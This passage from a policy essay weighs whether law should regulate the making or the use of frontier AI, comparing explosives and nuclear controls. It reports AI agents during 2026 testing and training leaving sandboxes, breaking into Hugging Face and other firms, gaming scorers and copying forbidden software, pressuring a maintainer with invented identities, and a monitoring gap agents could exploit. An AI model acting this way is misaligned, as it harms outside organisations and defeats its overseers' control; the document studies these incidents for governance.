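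The lawyer would instead ban specific abilities that could lead to catastrophe, such as a model's ability to copy itself, acquire resources on a large scale or deceive systematically. The essay's model is nuclear arms control, which uses figures such as 8 kilograms of plutonium and 25 kilograms of highly enriched uranium. The International Atomic Energy Agency uses these figures to plan inspections. They are the approximate amounts from which a country might make one bomb, not limits on what it may own. However, inspectors can weigh plutonium before anyone has built a bomb, whereas they can find an ability in an AI model only after someone has trained it.

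Supporters of a ban could set a legal limit on training compute and give the risk of extinction as the reason for it. A developer would then know in advance whether a training run was lawful, as a driver knows the speed limit. The limit might also forbid some safe training runs, as speed limits forbid some safe driving.

The lawyer expects companies to find ways around any compute limit. Toner and Fist give a similar example from American banking, where institutions must report transactions above $10,000 and many customers split large payments into smaller ones to avoid being reported. Legislators could add a general rule against artificial schemes, as Britain did for tax in 2013, but developers would then be less certain of what the law allowed.

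Another solution is to grant permission in stages. *Domestic frontier AI regulation* suggests requiring developers that plan to cross the compute threshold to undergo a risk assessment before training. Crossing the threshold would not in itself be forbidden. A developer would need to know only that it had to ask for permission, and officials could decide about later stages once they had more evidence.

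### Whether safety is a property of the model

Narayanan and Kapoor (2024) argue in *AI safety is not a model property* that examining a model alone seldom shows whether it is safe from misuse. One of their examples is phishing, in which a criminal sends an email that tricks somebody into opening a harmful link or attachment. The text of the email may look like any other message about an urgent deadline. The model that writes the text is not given the link or attachment, so it could reliably refuse to write phishing emails only by refusing to write any emails.

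They make the same point about biological weapons, since most of a would-be bioterrorist's questions would be about ordinary biology. They therefore want most defences outside the model, such as email filters that catch phishing whoever wrote it. They also think policymakers chose the 10²⁶ FLOP threshold rather arbitrarily.

Engineers have long assessed the safety of other machines for the settings where they will be used. *Upstream and Downstream AI Safety* (McDermid, Jia and Habli, 2025) gives the example of a self-driving car, which engineers assess for particular roads, speed limits and weather. Researchers on frontier AI more often study features that matter in many settings, such as a model's ability to escape human control.

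Narayanan and Kapoor apply their argument mainly to misuse and think it is weaker for accidents and several other failures. They also make exceptions for material that is harmful in any context, such as AI-generated sexual images of children. Their examples have little bearing on a model that deceives its own user, because that danger comes from the model's conduct.

Cullen (2024) replies in *AI Safety is Sometimes a Model Property* that some precautions work best on the model and others on the system or setting around it, so a general rule for or against either is unhelpful.

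Even if safety is not a property of an AI model, some abilities are dangerous in most people's hands. Dynamite's safety also depends on where it is used, since it is fairly safe in a quarry and deadly in a crowded station. But its explosive power is a property of the dynamite itself, which is one reason the law licenses the factory without waiting to see who buys the product. A regulator could treat a model's ability to break into well-defended computers the same way.

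This answer is convincing only if the model adds substantially to what people can already do. Narayanan and Kapoor call this addition *marginal risk*, and in 2024 they reported that it was low for open models that help people find software flaws automatically. They still wanted models tested for dangerous abilities, to give defenders early warning. They wanted outsiders to do the testing because a developer that found such abilities would have to admit to releasing a model that could help attackers.

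### What tests revealed about Claude Mythos

A test of this kind led Anthropic to withhold a model, Claude Mythos Preview, in the spring of 2026. *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries* reports that the company described the model as "strikingly capable" of finding and exploiting flaws in software. Anthropic said the model had already found thousands of *zero-day vulnerabilities*, flaws that the software's makers did not know about. In its report on the model, Anthropic gave the large increase in the model's abilities as the reason for not making it generally available.

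Anthropic instead gave access to selected partners, including JPMorgan Chase, Apple and Microsoft, through Project Glasswing, a programme for finding and fixing flaws in important software. The same hacking ability was useful to them for defence, which supports Narayanan and Kapoor's point about context. But Anthropic did not need to know who the customers would be to tell that general access would be dangerous.

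Anthropic therefore learned enough after training to restrict the model before release. But the tests came too late to help anyone decide whether to train it, and by then its weights were worth stealing. Ball writes that Mythos was about as capable as the trend predicted for its size and training compute, and that people had predicted expert-level hacking for years. If he is right, officials could have expected before training that a model of this size might be dangerous, though they could not have known exactly what it would be able to do. That would have justified reviewing the training run early, but it is weaker evidence for banning it.

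Anthropic made the decision itself, and a company may benefit from the publicity when it says its model is too powerful to release. Ball acknowledges that some people doubted the danger, but replies that the partner companies took it seriously, as did the heads of the Federal Reserve and the Treasury, who called an urgent meeting of bank leaders. Their reaction makes the danger more plausible, but independent tests would be better evidence.

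Anthropic later released another model as two products. Fable 5, for general use, had safeguards that blocked high-risk tasks in fields such as biology and cybersecurity. Mythos 5, for a small number of trusted partners, had the relevant safeguards lifted. Anthropic describes them as two configurations of one model, so an official who assessed only the model could not have judged separately how dangerous each product was.

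This arrangement works only if the safeguards work. The export-control order that made Anthropic suspend its newest models in June covered both products. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) says that the order gave no specific details, but that the company believed the government had learned of a way to bypass the safeguards. If Anthropic understood the concern correctly, testing before release had not settled whether the public version was safe.

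### Rules that need less foresight

When officials know little about a model in advance, a mild rule is safer than a strict one because mistakes in applying it do less damage. Suppose ten training runs a year cross a threshold and only one of them would produce a dangerous model. A duty to give notice would require some paperwork from the developers of the other nine, while a ban would deprive the public of nine useful models.

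Requiring makers only to give notice takes the least foresight. Toner and Fist favoured a register in which developers would report their planned and completed frontier models, along with the compute used, test results and security measures. In 2023 they thought it was too early to require licences or particular tests, partly because experts had not agreed on which tests to use and government agencies lacked expertise. They suggested first requiring developers to report the tests they were already running, and later making the best of these legally required.

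A legislature could go further and require tests during training. Developers routinely save copies of a model's weights, called *checkpoints*, during training. The law could require them to test a checkpoint each time the compute used had doubled, and to stop training if the model reached a specified level of dangerous ability. Officials would not have to predict what the finished model could do, but would have to set the limit low enough to allow for abilities that grew between tests or that new tools might add later.

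Conditional permission requires more judgement, because officials must decide in advance which precautions are good enough. British officials have done this for explosives factories since 1875, though they could not predict which ones would have accidents. For AI, a regulator could allow a training run on condition that the developer guarded the weights and tested the checkpoints, and could withdraw permission if the results were bad. Officials would then have much of the power that Howard fears, but they would have to base their decisions on evidence from the model itself.

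A ban requires the most foresight if it is meant to stop only dangerous models. Some supporters of a ban would give up nine useful models to prevent one that might kill everyone, and they doubt that tests could reliably identify the dangerous one. A limit on compute makes sense to them because officials can enforce it without knowing anything about a particular model. But officials would have to keep lowering the limit as methods improved. *The Closing Window* warns that if a single consumer graphics chip were ever enough to train a catastrophically dangerous model, controls on compute would probably become unworkable.

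## Whether AI systems do harm before release

Officials who can't tell in advance whether an AI model will be dangerous might prefer to regulate it only once it is released, but this is safe only if the model can do no harm before then. Explosives can do harm before they leave the factory. On January 19, 1917, a fire at a factory in Silvertown, in east London, set off about 50 tons of TNT, killing 73 people and damaging tens of thousands of buildings. The TNT had not yet reached the army, so no rule on selling or firing explosives could have prevented the explosion.

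If a model can harm outsiders before any customer has used it, rules on distribution and on customers' use apply too late to prevent that harm. Rules on the developer's own use might still prevent it, so it matters whether the developer was training the model, testing it or using it when the harm occurred. In 2026 two developers and a government institute disclosed incidents that help to show whether and at what stage such harm occurs.

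### The breach of Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI was measuring how well its models could hack. It ran them as *agents*, copies of a model that can use software tools and work through long tasks without help. OpenAI ran the test in a sandbox and switched off some safeguards to see everything the models could do. On July 8 agents reached the public internet. Between July 11 and July 13 they broke into Hugging Face, where they ran commands on 41 servers, copied four private collections of code, and obtained credentials and a limited amount of internal data. Most of the activity came from a research model that OpenAI never meant to release. The rest came from GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI also sells with its safeguards on.

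OpenAI let two researchers from METR and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety group, investigate on its premises for six days. In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) estimate that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated from one another exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. Because of a mistake in the test's design, many had tasks that nobody could complete, and they looked for ways to cheat. OpenAI thinks they were looking for the answers, while Wijk and colleagues think they were mainly trying to learn how the automatic scorer worked. The agents' written reasoning shows that they identified the attack as outside their assigned tasks and went ahead.

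Hugging Face announced the break-in on July 16 without knowing who was responsible, and OpenAI connected the break-in to its own test only on July 20. A monitoring tool had already raised an alert on June 27, but the staff on duty advised that the test could continue. On July 5 OpenAI discovered that agents had taken control of one of its internal services. It repaired the service and resumed testing two days later.

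The problems had begun during training. On May 8 an agent in a training run could not open some documents it needed, so it tried and failed to break into an internal service. On May 13 another agent in training used someone else's Hugging Face access token, which had leaked onto the internet, to search for a missing file. The damage was trivial, but a model that OpenAI was still making had used an outsider's account without authorisation.

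### Other incidents in tests and training

After OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic searched the records of 141,006 of its own test runs. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes six runs in which Claude models broke into the systems of three organisations, the earliest in April. Anthropic had told the models they were in a simulation with no internet access, but they did have access because of a misunderstanding with Irregular, the contractor that supplied the test environment.

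In four of the runs, the invented target shared its name with a real company. Claude Opus 4.7 attacked the real company, took credentials and gained access to a database of several hundred rows of the company's data. In another run, Mythos 5 published a malicious software package, which stayed online for about an hour and ran on 15 real systems. One of these systems belonged to a security company, and the model used that company's credentials to get further into the company's systems. In the last run, an internal research model scanned roughly 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application.

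The three models responded differently to signs that the targets were real. Opus 4.7 noted in its written reasoning that they were real and carried on. Mythos 5 considered the possibility but concluded that it was in a simulation after all. The research model, the newest of the three, stopped. Anthropic warns against drawing firm conclusions from so few cases and regards the incidents as closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure.

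The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) found similar conduct in its own tests. It ran a hacking exercise 122 times in total with seven models, deliberately giving them internet access and switching off the developers' hacking filters. AISI's *Incident Report* counts 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations, in ten of the runs, between July 25 and July 28. Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions, in nine of its 43 runs (about one in five), and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in a single run.

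In the worst case, an agent tried to insert malicious code into a public software project and invented several identities to press the project's maintainer to accept it. The maintainer refused. AISI found no harm, though it says that in several cases harm was only narrowly avoided, because somebody was vigilant. Both models were already in use elsewhere, so this is not strictly a case of harm before release, but nobody could buy them in the form that AISI tested.

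In another incident at OpenAI, on September 20, a research model exploited a configuration error during training and gained limited internet access, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. OpenAI says it contained the incident, and the reports name no victim. The company paused training of its most capable models until October 1.

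The case for an industry pattern is stronger now than after the first two disclosures, when the law firm Lowenstein Sandler cautioned that they did not establish one. METR has since documented dozens more incidents across all the major AI companies, according to The Decoder. NDTV's *OpenAI Alerts Over 100 Groups About Rogue AI Agent Activity* reports that OpenAI has told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents. The company is still searching about 50 petabytes of data for further incidents. These numbers probably include many minor cases, and OpenAI says the attack on Hugging Face is the most serious it has found.

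Nobody has reported a death or injury from these incidents. The victims lost data and credentials, and presumably spent time and money on repairs. The incidents are good evidence that a model can harm strangers before release, but the harm has been far less severe than at Silvertown.

### Making or use

People who consider the making of AI hazardous in itself can point to how OpenAI trained the research model. *Reinforcement learning* is a stage after pretraining in which the developer sets a model tasks, scores its attempts and adjusts the weights to make high-scoring behaviour more likely. The model therefore has to act while the developer is still making it. OpenAI told one agent to recreate a piece of software without seeing the original. The agent found a way to reach the original and copied it. It received a good score, so the training made such behaviour more likely. OpenAI later reviewed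 part of one training run and found that, as the run went on, the model had more often probed systems outside its tasks, which is the behaviour that did the damage in July.

Howard could reply that in every incident somebody had connected a model to tools and run it, which he counts as deployment. He would regulate deployment inside the company too, so the remaining dispute is mostly about what the law should require of such deployment.

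None of these incidents happened during pretraining, when a model only predicts text and has nothing to act on. Anthropic has delayed its next pretraining run to improve security and alignment, not because pretraining had hurt anyone. The incidents therefore give little support for licensing pretraining as a way to prevent accidents during it. Supporters of such a licence have to rely on what might happen to the model later, or on what it might do.

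Three kinds of rule could have applied to the incidents, and none of them would clearly have covered every one.

| Incident | Control of training | Control of the developer's internal operation | Control of test conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI training runs, May | Yes | Only if it covered models still in training | No |
| Breach of Hugging Face, July | Indirectly, by catching the behaviour earlier | Yes | Yes |
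| Breaches in Anthropic's tests, from April | Doubtful | Yes | Yes, if it also bound contractors |
| AISI's tests, July | Doubtful | No, since AISI was not the developer | Yes, if it bound public bodies |
| OpenAI training run, September | Yes | Only if it covered models still in training | No |

A licence granted before training would have done little by itself, because in the spring nobody knew how the research model would behave. Requiring OpenAI to monitor the model during training, and to stop training if the model began attacking its surroundings, would have been more useful. OpenAI had most of the evidence in its records but examined it closely only after the breach.

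Regulating internal operation would also cover employees who use an unreleased model for ordinary work. None of the breaches described here started that way. But OpenAI has described a newer model that, when it met a restriction, often kept looking for ways to act outside its sandbox, whereas earlier models would have stopped and returned to the user. A model like that could cause trouble during ordinary work as well as during testing.

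Rules on test conditions would cover the most serious incidents, but they could also discourage testing. Developers run these tests to find out how dangerous a model is, and people who want control before release generally want more of them. If the rules made testing slow or legally risky, a developer might test less and release a model it understood less well. The tests are also hard to scale down, because measuring a model's full hacking ability requires running the whole model at full strength.

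AISI's incident also raises the question of whether such rules should apply to the state. An exemption like the Crown's under the Explosives Act 1875 would leave out AISI, one of the few bodies outside the AI companies to run frontier models with the safeguards off.

### Whether existing law and better containment would be enough

Hugging Face reported the break-in to the police before it knew the source. Its chief executive, Delangue, later said he strongly believed OpenAI had no malicious intent, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. If he is right, a claim for negligence is more promising than a prosecution.

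Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI missed several signs and failed to act on them, and a plaintiff's lawyer would certainly bring up the June 27 alert. Anthropic has likewise written that checking the internet connections beforehand and watching the tests as they ran would have helped reveal its problem sooner. However, a victim cannot sue over a break-in it doesn't know about. Two of the three organisations in Anthropic's tests had not noticed anything until the company told them, about three months after the earliest incident. A factory explosion is obvious, but a break-in may go unnoticed, so a duty to search the records and tell victims would add a protection that negligence law cannot.

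Some evidence supports the argument that containment would suffice. OpenAI found that a model's tendency to attack other systems during the test could fall more than a hundredfold when the model ran with the instructions and software that customers get. Anthropic says its ordinary safeguards would have blocked what Claude did. But both companies had turned safeguards off to measure the models' full abilities, and they will want to do so again. During such a test, safety depends on the sandbox and whoever is watching it.

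OpenAI says the system it now uses to monitor its models' written reasoning would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) reports that the system adds about 20 percent to the computing needed to run the models it covers. OpenAI expects staff to pause the work if they can't establish within 30 minutes that a serious alert is false.

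The sandboxes have a worse record. OpenAI paused reinforcement learning on its latest models for two weeks in August while it strengthened its research systems, but the September incident still happened. It then set teams of agents to attack the improved defences, and they again escaped from sandboxes and reached the internet, through previously unknown software flaws. OpenAI repaired the flaws and said it had found no easy way out that its monitors would have missed. But in a separate review, METR and Redwood Research found a weakness that agents could have used to hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring, and they had not verified OpenAI's repairs, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

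Better containment would probably have prevented most of the incidents so far. A correctly configured network would have been enough to prevent Anthropic's. Containment is less certain to hold against stronger models, because the builders of a sandbox have to find its flaws before the model does. OpenAI now thinks the responsible course is to train frontier models without live internet access. A legislature could require that of every developer without deciding which models anyone may make. Such a rule would limit whom an accident could reach, as the distance rules for explosives factories do.

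### Theft of weights

A model can also do harm before release if somebody steals it. A thief who copied the weights of a finished but unreleased model could use it without the monitoring and filters that run on the developer's servers. The weights are worth stealing even before training ends, since a copy saved partway through may already have most of the final model's abilities.

Developers say they have tightened their security. Anthropic's 18,000 repairs and restricted computing clusters are part of that effort. After the Hugging Face breach, OpenAI moved the saved copies of the research model and its relatives into restricted storage, removed the available copies from their original locations and began changing the encryption keys. These are the companies' own accounts, which outsiders have little means of checking.

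The July events give some reason for doubt. On July 19, agents running another of OpenAI's unreleased models gained administrator control over part of the company's research computing, including tokens for the service that stores its passwords and keys. OpenAI's report doesn't mention any theft of weights or explain whether the agents could have reached any. Still, a skilled intruder might have exploited the same weaknesses. Anthropic says that its tests ran on machines with no access to its sensitive systems and that Claude did not copy itself to outside systems.

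There is little public evidence of AI models being stolen from their developers. Meta's LLaMA leaked in 2023 after the company had shared it with researchers, so the failure was in how Meta distributed it. The same year an intruder entered OpenAI's internal messaging system and copied details of its technology, but did not reach the systems that held its models. In January 2026 an American jury convicted Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, of stealing trade secrets about the company's AI chips and supercomputers. These cases show that people are willing to steal from AI developers and that insiders can do it, but none involved the theft of a frontier model's weights from the company that trained it. A developer might be slow to admit such a theft, or might not notice it, because copying a file leaves the original in place.

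The risk of theft mainly supports rules on storage, such as limits on who can access a model's weights and a duty to report suspected theft. Those rules would have to take effect during training, when the first valuable copy of the weights exists. The risk would justify banning training only if no developer could protect the weights from the thieves likely to want them.

### Safety cases for training

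After the July breach, OpenAI began using safety cases for training AI models. Engineers normally prepare these documents for finished systems. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines a *safety case* as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. Industries in which failures can kill people have long used them. In 2024, Anthropic had already published sketches of safety cases that would ideally put an upper bound on the probability of catastrophe from training or deploying a model.

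In a safety case for a training run, a developer might argue that the model cannot reach the internet, that monitors would notice if it did, and that staff could then stop it before it hurt anyone. The developer would have to support each step with evidence, such as the results of attacks on its own sandbox, and show that the steps don't all depend on the same thing. In July the agents used one shared internal service both to reach the internet and to communicate with one another, so a safety case that treated the barriers to each as independent would have been wrong.

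OpenAI's earlier rules for itself took effect too late. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) requires safeguards before deployment for a model of "High" capability, and also during development for one that reaches "Critical". More than three weeks after its agents had broken into Hugging Face, OpenAI concluded on August 7 that a forthcoming model, Astra, might be Critical in hacking. That month it acknowledged in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* that the risks of developing and testing models internally grow as the models become more capable.

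In September, OpenAI's chief of global affairs wrote that the company wanted to work with Congress on mandatory safety rules based on capability (Lehane, *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, 2026). By November, OpenAI had introduced safety cases and was demanding stronger evidence of aligned behaviour throughout training (*Managing frontier AI risk*, 2026). A model now has to pass a safety review before it moves from research to internal use, and again before release. A review at the end of the research stage would come too late for incidents like those of May and September, so the evidence OpenAI demands during training matters more.

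Under these promises, OpenAI stopped training twice in 2026 and held back a finished model, GPT-6.1 Astra, faster than any legislature could have acted. But OpenAI writes the standard, produces the evidence and decides whether the evidence is good enough. The bodies that oversee those decisions, its Safety Advisory Group and a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, belong to the same organisation. Nothing obliges a rival to show the same restraint, and a company that is losing ground can relax a standard it set for itself.

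Outside investigators can only partly make up for this while they need a company's permission to investigate, which inspectors under the Explosives Act did not. OpenAI chose the dates that Wijk and colleagues could examine, left the earlier training incidents out of their scope, and could remove any non-public information from what they published. They say the company removed nothing important to their conclusions, except where their report notes it. They also admit they worried that a developer who disliked the result might not invite investigators after the next serious incident. This worry affected some of their judgements in drafting and editing the report, though they stand by its conclusions.

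## What changes when the dangerous thing is software

An inspector under the Explosives Act could weigh the powder in a store and compare the result with the owner's records. If some was missing, somebody else probably had it. Nobody can detect the theft of model weights this way, because a thief who copies a file leaves the original in place. Software also differs from explosives in what people need to make it, how the law can describe it, whether it counts as speech and how easily it crosses borders. Some of these differences support regulating making, and others count against it.

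### Copying

Detonating an explosive uses it up, so a stolen supply eventually runs out, but an AI model's weights can be used repeatedly, and anyone who has a copy can make more. A model with a trillion weights, each stored in one byte, takes up a terabyte. That fits on a portable drive, and someone with a connection of one gigabit per second could send it abroad in a little over two hours.

Gun plans have already shown how hard it is to recall a file. In May 2013 the Texas company Defense Distributed published files for printing a plastic pistol called the Liberator. The State Department made the company take them down within days, but by then people had downloaded them about 100,000 times, and other websites kept offering copies.

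Copying also changes how risks add up. Suppose 100 quarries each have a 1 in 100 chance of losing their explosives to a thief in a given year. On average, one of them will, and the thief will get about 1 percent of the total stock. Now suppose 100 companies hold the weights of one model and each runs the same independent risk. The chance that at least one of them loses the weights is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63 percent, compared with 1 percent if only the developer held them. A single theft can make the whole model available to anyone.

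Controlling who has a model therefore gets harder with every extra holder, and the law has the best chance of preventing its spread while there is one copy or none. Klyman and Piliero think that once a model exists, it is almost impossible to stop the model from spreading or to make it incapable of misuse, because it is software.

That view is right about published weights but too pessimistic about unpublished ones. A developer that keeps the weights on its own servers can correct a fault for every customer at once, or shut the service down, as Anthropic did in June 2026. A dynamite manufacturer has no such control over the cases it has sold. The developer can also delete a model that proves too dangerous. So the ease of copying is a stronger reason to guard the first copy and control publication than to forbid training.

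A copy needs a machine to run on, so the law could also regulate the machine. Running a trillion-weight model at a useful speed takes about a terabyte of fast memory. The hardware costs several hundred thousand dollars, though a customer can rent it by the hour. This obstacle doesn't last long, because models small enough for a consumer graphics card match frontier performance within a year, according to an August 2025 finding in Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*.

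### Chips compared with uranium

If the finished product is so hard to control, a government might control the ingredients instead. Klyman and Piliero think nuclear weapons and AI differ in most important ways but share one fortunate similarity, their dependence on finite physical inputs. A bomb needs enriched uranium or plutonium, and an advanced model needs advanced chips. The United States and China control more than two-thirds of the world's supply of the necessary computing power. Chip production is also concentrated. TSMC, a Taiwanese company, makes most of the advanced chips, and only ASML, a Dutch company, makes the machines that print their finest features.

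The computer scientist Togelius (2023) rejects the comparison in *AI safety regulation threatens our digital freedoms*. He points out that uranium comes from only a few places, that enriching it takes centrifuges with no other purpose, and that a weapons programme involves billions of dollars and thousands of people. Training an AI model consists largely of multiplying tables of numbers, which any of the world's billions of computers can do. He concludes that effective rules would have to cover what people do on their own laptops and phones, and that an agency with the power to watch all of this would be a nightmare. He would regulate products, such as software for credit scoring or cancer diagnosis, but not the underlying technology.

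| | Bomb-grade uranium | Advanced AI chips |
|---|---|---|
| Amount needed | About 25 kilograms for one bomb | Tens of thousands of chips for one frontier training run |
| Other uses | Few, such as naval reactors | Very many, including medical research and ordinary business software |
| What is left afterwards | Nothing usable | The same chips, ready for another run |
| What a much smaller amount can do | No nuclear explosion | A smaller model, or the same one after a much longer wait |

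The comparisons in the table support Togelius, except the one on amount. A thief could carry a bomb's worth of uranium in a van, whereas the computers for a frontier training run fill a large building. Any computer can do the arithmetic, but an ordinary one would take far too long. A good consumer graphics card does around 10¹⁴ operations a second, so it would need more than 30,000 years for a run of 10²⁶ operations. Thirty thousand owners could pool their cards and try to finish in a year, but home internet connections would slow them badly.

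So today, a rule on frontier training would not require anyone to monitor personal computers. Togelius's fear becomes more realistic as developers find ways to train with less computation. If the computation needed fell tenfold each year, which is Epoch AI's best guess, after three years 32 such cards could train an equally capable model in a year. A regulator who wanted to keep controlling the same ability would then have to monitor computers in people's homes.

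Togelius also argues that a law aimed at one method will push researchers to another. He was criticising proposals to regulate models above a certain number of *parameters* (weights), a threshold that a developer could avoid by linking several smaller models. A compute threshold is harder to avoid because it counts the arithmetic operations used in training, whatever the method, though drafters would still have to specify whether to add together the compute used to train the smaller models.

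Klyman and Piliero say that Nvidia, the main designer of AI chips, has repeatedly got round American controls on chip exports. By contrast, they say, reactors, nuclear fuel, centrifuges and nuclear scientists are relatively easy to notice as they cross a border. *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* (2025), an essay in AI Frontiers, argues that the nuclear model inflates expectations and distracts from practical rules for each sector.

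### How long a national rule would last

A national rule on making AI does not stop people in other countries from making it and giving it away. How much this matters depends on how far open-weight models trail *closed* ones, whose weights the developer keeps private. Epoch AI reported on May 29, 2026 that the most capable open-weight models had trailed by an average of four months since January. The gap in scores was about the same as that between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5.

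The lag is longer for some abilities, such as hacking, where Epoch AI put it at six to seven months on October 16. The best open-weight model for hacking was then GLM-5.3, from the Chinese company Z.ai. Models may also score higher on well-known public tests than their abilities justify. A LessWrong post, *How far behind are open models*, compares public and private tests and argues that public tests understate the lag by almost a factor of two. If so, a measured lag of four months would really be nearly eight.

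Even the longer figures leave little time. On October 29 Epoch AI reported that GLM-5.3 had turned security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks on six releases, for roughly $1,000 each. The fixes were already public but had not yet reached users.

Suppose Congress banned American companies from training models beyond some level of ability. If Z.ai and its competitors kept their present pace, Americans could download a comparable model several months after an American company would have finished one. The law would delay the danger by less than a year and move its source abroad. This is one of the better arguments against a purely national ban, and it also favours spending on defences that work no matter who made the model.

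But the lag is between followers and a leader that keeps advancing, and the followers may depend on that leader. They can train their models to imitate the leader's answers, copy ideas that the leader has shown to work, and hire the leader's staff. If the law stopped the leaders, the followers might slow down too, although nobody has measured by how much. Even a delay of a few months can be useful. Anthropic's partners in Project Glasswing are using that time to repair software before attackers have a model as good at finding flaws as Mythos.

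The lag doesn't make rules on use work either. An American law on use can't reach a criminal in another country who has downloaded GLM-5.3, just as an American law on training can't reach Z.ai.

### Software that the law already forbids people to make

Legislators have banned the making of certain software and electronic tools for decades. Article 6 of the Budapest Convention, a 2001 cybercrime treaty that roughly 80 countries have joined, requires members to make it a crime to produce, sell or distribute a program "designed or adapted primarily" for offences such as breaking into computers. The requirement applies only when the person intends the program to be used for such an offence. The drafters decided that covering only programs with no lawful use would be too narrow, because prosecutors would find it very hard to prove that a program had none. They also rejected a ban on every program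 that could help a criminal. The article expressly protects people who make tools for authorised testing, and a country may opt out of the ban on making.

Under British law, whether making a hacking tool is a crime depends only on the maker's intention. Section 3A of the Computer Misuse Act 1990, which Parliament added in 2006, punishes anyone who makes or adapts an "article", including a program, intending it to be used for a computer crime. The maximum sentence is two years. The law is stricter about supplying an article, which is an offence even if the supplier only believes it is likely to be used that way.

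Britain's newest example concerns AI. Section 72 of the *Crime and Policing Act 2026* makes it an offence to make, adapt, possess or supply "a thing for use for creating" sexual abuse images of children. A "thing" can be a program, data or an online service, and the maximum sentence is five years. The images were already illegal, however they were produced. But according to the government's factsheet on the Act, offenders were training ordinary image models further on abuse material and selling the results, and the law did not yet cover those models. Parliament decided that the existing rules on use were not enough.

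The Act received Royal Assent on April 29, 2026, but only some of it took effect on June 29, according to *Crime and Policing Act 2026* (2026), a briefing for police forces by the law firm DWF. The official text of August 25 still marked section 72 as not in force. Another DWF briefing lists "image generators" among the provisions in force, but this may refer to the Act's separate offence of creating or distributing "nudification tools". Clyde & Co's *The Crime and Policing Act 2026* describes these as AI tools for making fake intimate images.

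| Law | What people may not make | What decides whether the law applies |
|---|---|---|
| US wiretapping law, 1968 | A device for secretly intercepting communications | Whether its design makes it primarily useful for that |
| US Digital Millennium Copyright Act, 1998 | Technology that breaks copy protection | Its primary design, its lack of other significant commercial uses, or how the seller markets it |
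| Budapest Convention, 2001 | A program for computer crime | Its primary design and the maker's intention |
| UK Computer Misuse Act, section 3A | Any article for computer crime | The maker's intention |
| UK Crime and Policing Act 2026, section 72 | A generator of child abuse images | Whether somebody made or adapted it for that use |

None of these laws requires anybody to have used the tool, so they are precedents for regulating the making of software before anyone does harm with it. Their shared limitation is that each depends on what the tool is mainly for. When a Senate committee explained the wiretapping law in 1968, it listed among its examples a transmitter disguised as a martini olive, which has hardly any honest use. An ordinary tape recorder can also record a private conversation, but the law doesn't prohibit making one.

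A frontier model, like the tape recorder, has many legitimate uses. Even Mythos was not primarily a tool for crime, and a prosecutor could not show that Anthropic had trained it to be one. The British government says its new offence "will not criminalise AI developers" and targets people who optimise models to make abuse images.

A purpose test does fit the second maker in the chain. Section 3A already covers somebody who removes an open model's safeguards, trains it on stolen passwords and sells it on a criminal forum, because that person has adapted a program for computer crime. Harcourt's law of 1883 dealt with bomb-makers in much the same way. The test is valuable here, but it does nothing about a company that trains a dangerous model for respectable reasons.

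Such offences can also criminalise testers, who have to try to produce illegal images to find out whether a model can. The Act therefore has a separate defence for testing, and ministers will be able to authorise AI developers and charities such as the Internet Watch Foundation to test models, according to the government's press release *New law to tackle AI child abuse images at source*. A ban on AI models with dangerous abilities would need a similar exception.

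### Whether code is speech

In the United States, a rule about software may also have to comply with the First Amendment, which restricts the government's power to limit speech. Togelius believes that freedom of speech includes a "freedom to compute". American courts have been more cautious. Three appeal courts considered the question about 25 years ago, and their decisions depended partly on the difference between *source code*, which programmers write and can read, and *object code*, the translation that a computer runs.

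In *Bernstein v. United States Department of Justice* (1999), a professor wanted to publish the source code of an encryption method, and export rules required him to get a licence first. The Ninth Circuit held that the source code counted as expression because cryptographers used source code to express their ideas precisely and to check one another's work. The court later withdrew the opinion to rehear the case, but the dispute became moot before the rehearing.

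In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), another professor challenged the same rules because he wanted to put encryption code on his website. The Sixth Circuit went further and held that the First Amendment protects source code in general, because programmers use it to exchange ideas. It compared code to a musical score, which most people also cannot read. But it accepted that code also makes computers do things, and held that courts should account for this by applying *intermediate scrutiny*. Under this test, a rule can stand if it serves an important public interest unrelated to suppressing speech and restricts no more speech than it needs to.

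The defendant in *Universal City Studios v. Corley* (2001) had posted software that unlocked encrypted DVDs. The Second Circuit reasoned that a programmer's instructions to a computer are never protected speech, a program's communication with an ordinary user sometimes is, and code that one programmer shows another generally is. It still upheld the copyright law's ban on distributing the software, because the ban targeted the code's ability to unlock DVDs rather than the information it conveyed.

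The latest ruling again involves Defense Distributed, which sued over a 2018 New Jersey law. The law made it a crime to give anyone in the state who was not a licensed gunmaker digital instructions that "may be used" to program a 3D printer to make a gun. It also forbids unlicensed people to print one. On February 12, 2026, the Third Circuit ruled against the company in *Defense Distributed v. Attorney General of New Jersey* (opinion by Krause, 2026).

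Judge Krause agreed with the earlier courts that the First Amendment can cover code, but held that whoever claims protection must show that the particular use of the code communicates ideas. The amendment does not cover purely functional code, which has no expressive purpose or use. She rejected the comparison with a musical score because a score cannot carry out a task simply by existing. Borrowing an example from the legal scholar Orin Kerr, she noted that robbing a bank is an instructive way to teach bank robbery, but that this does not make the robbery speech.

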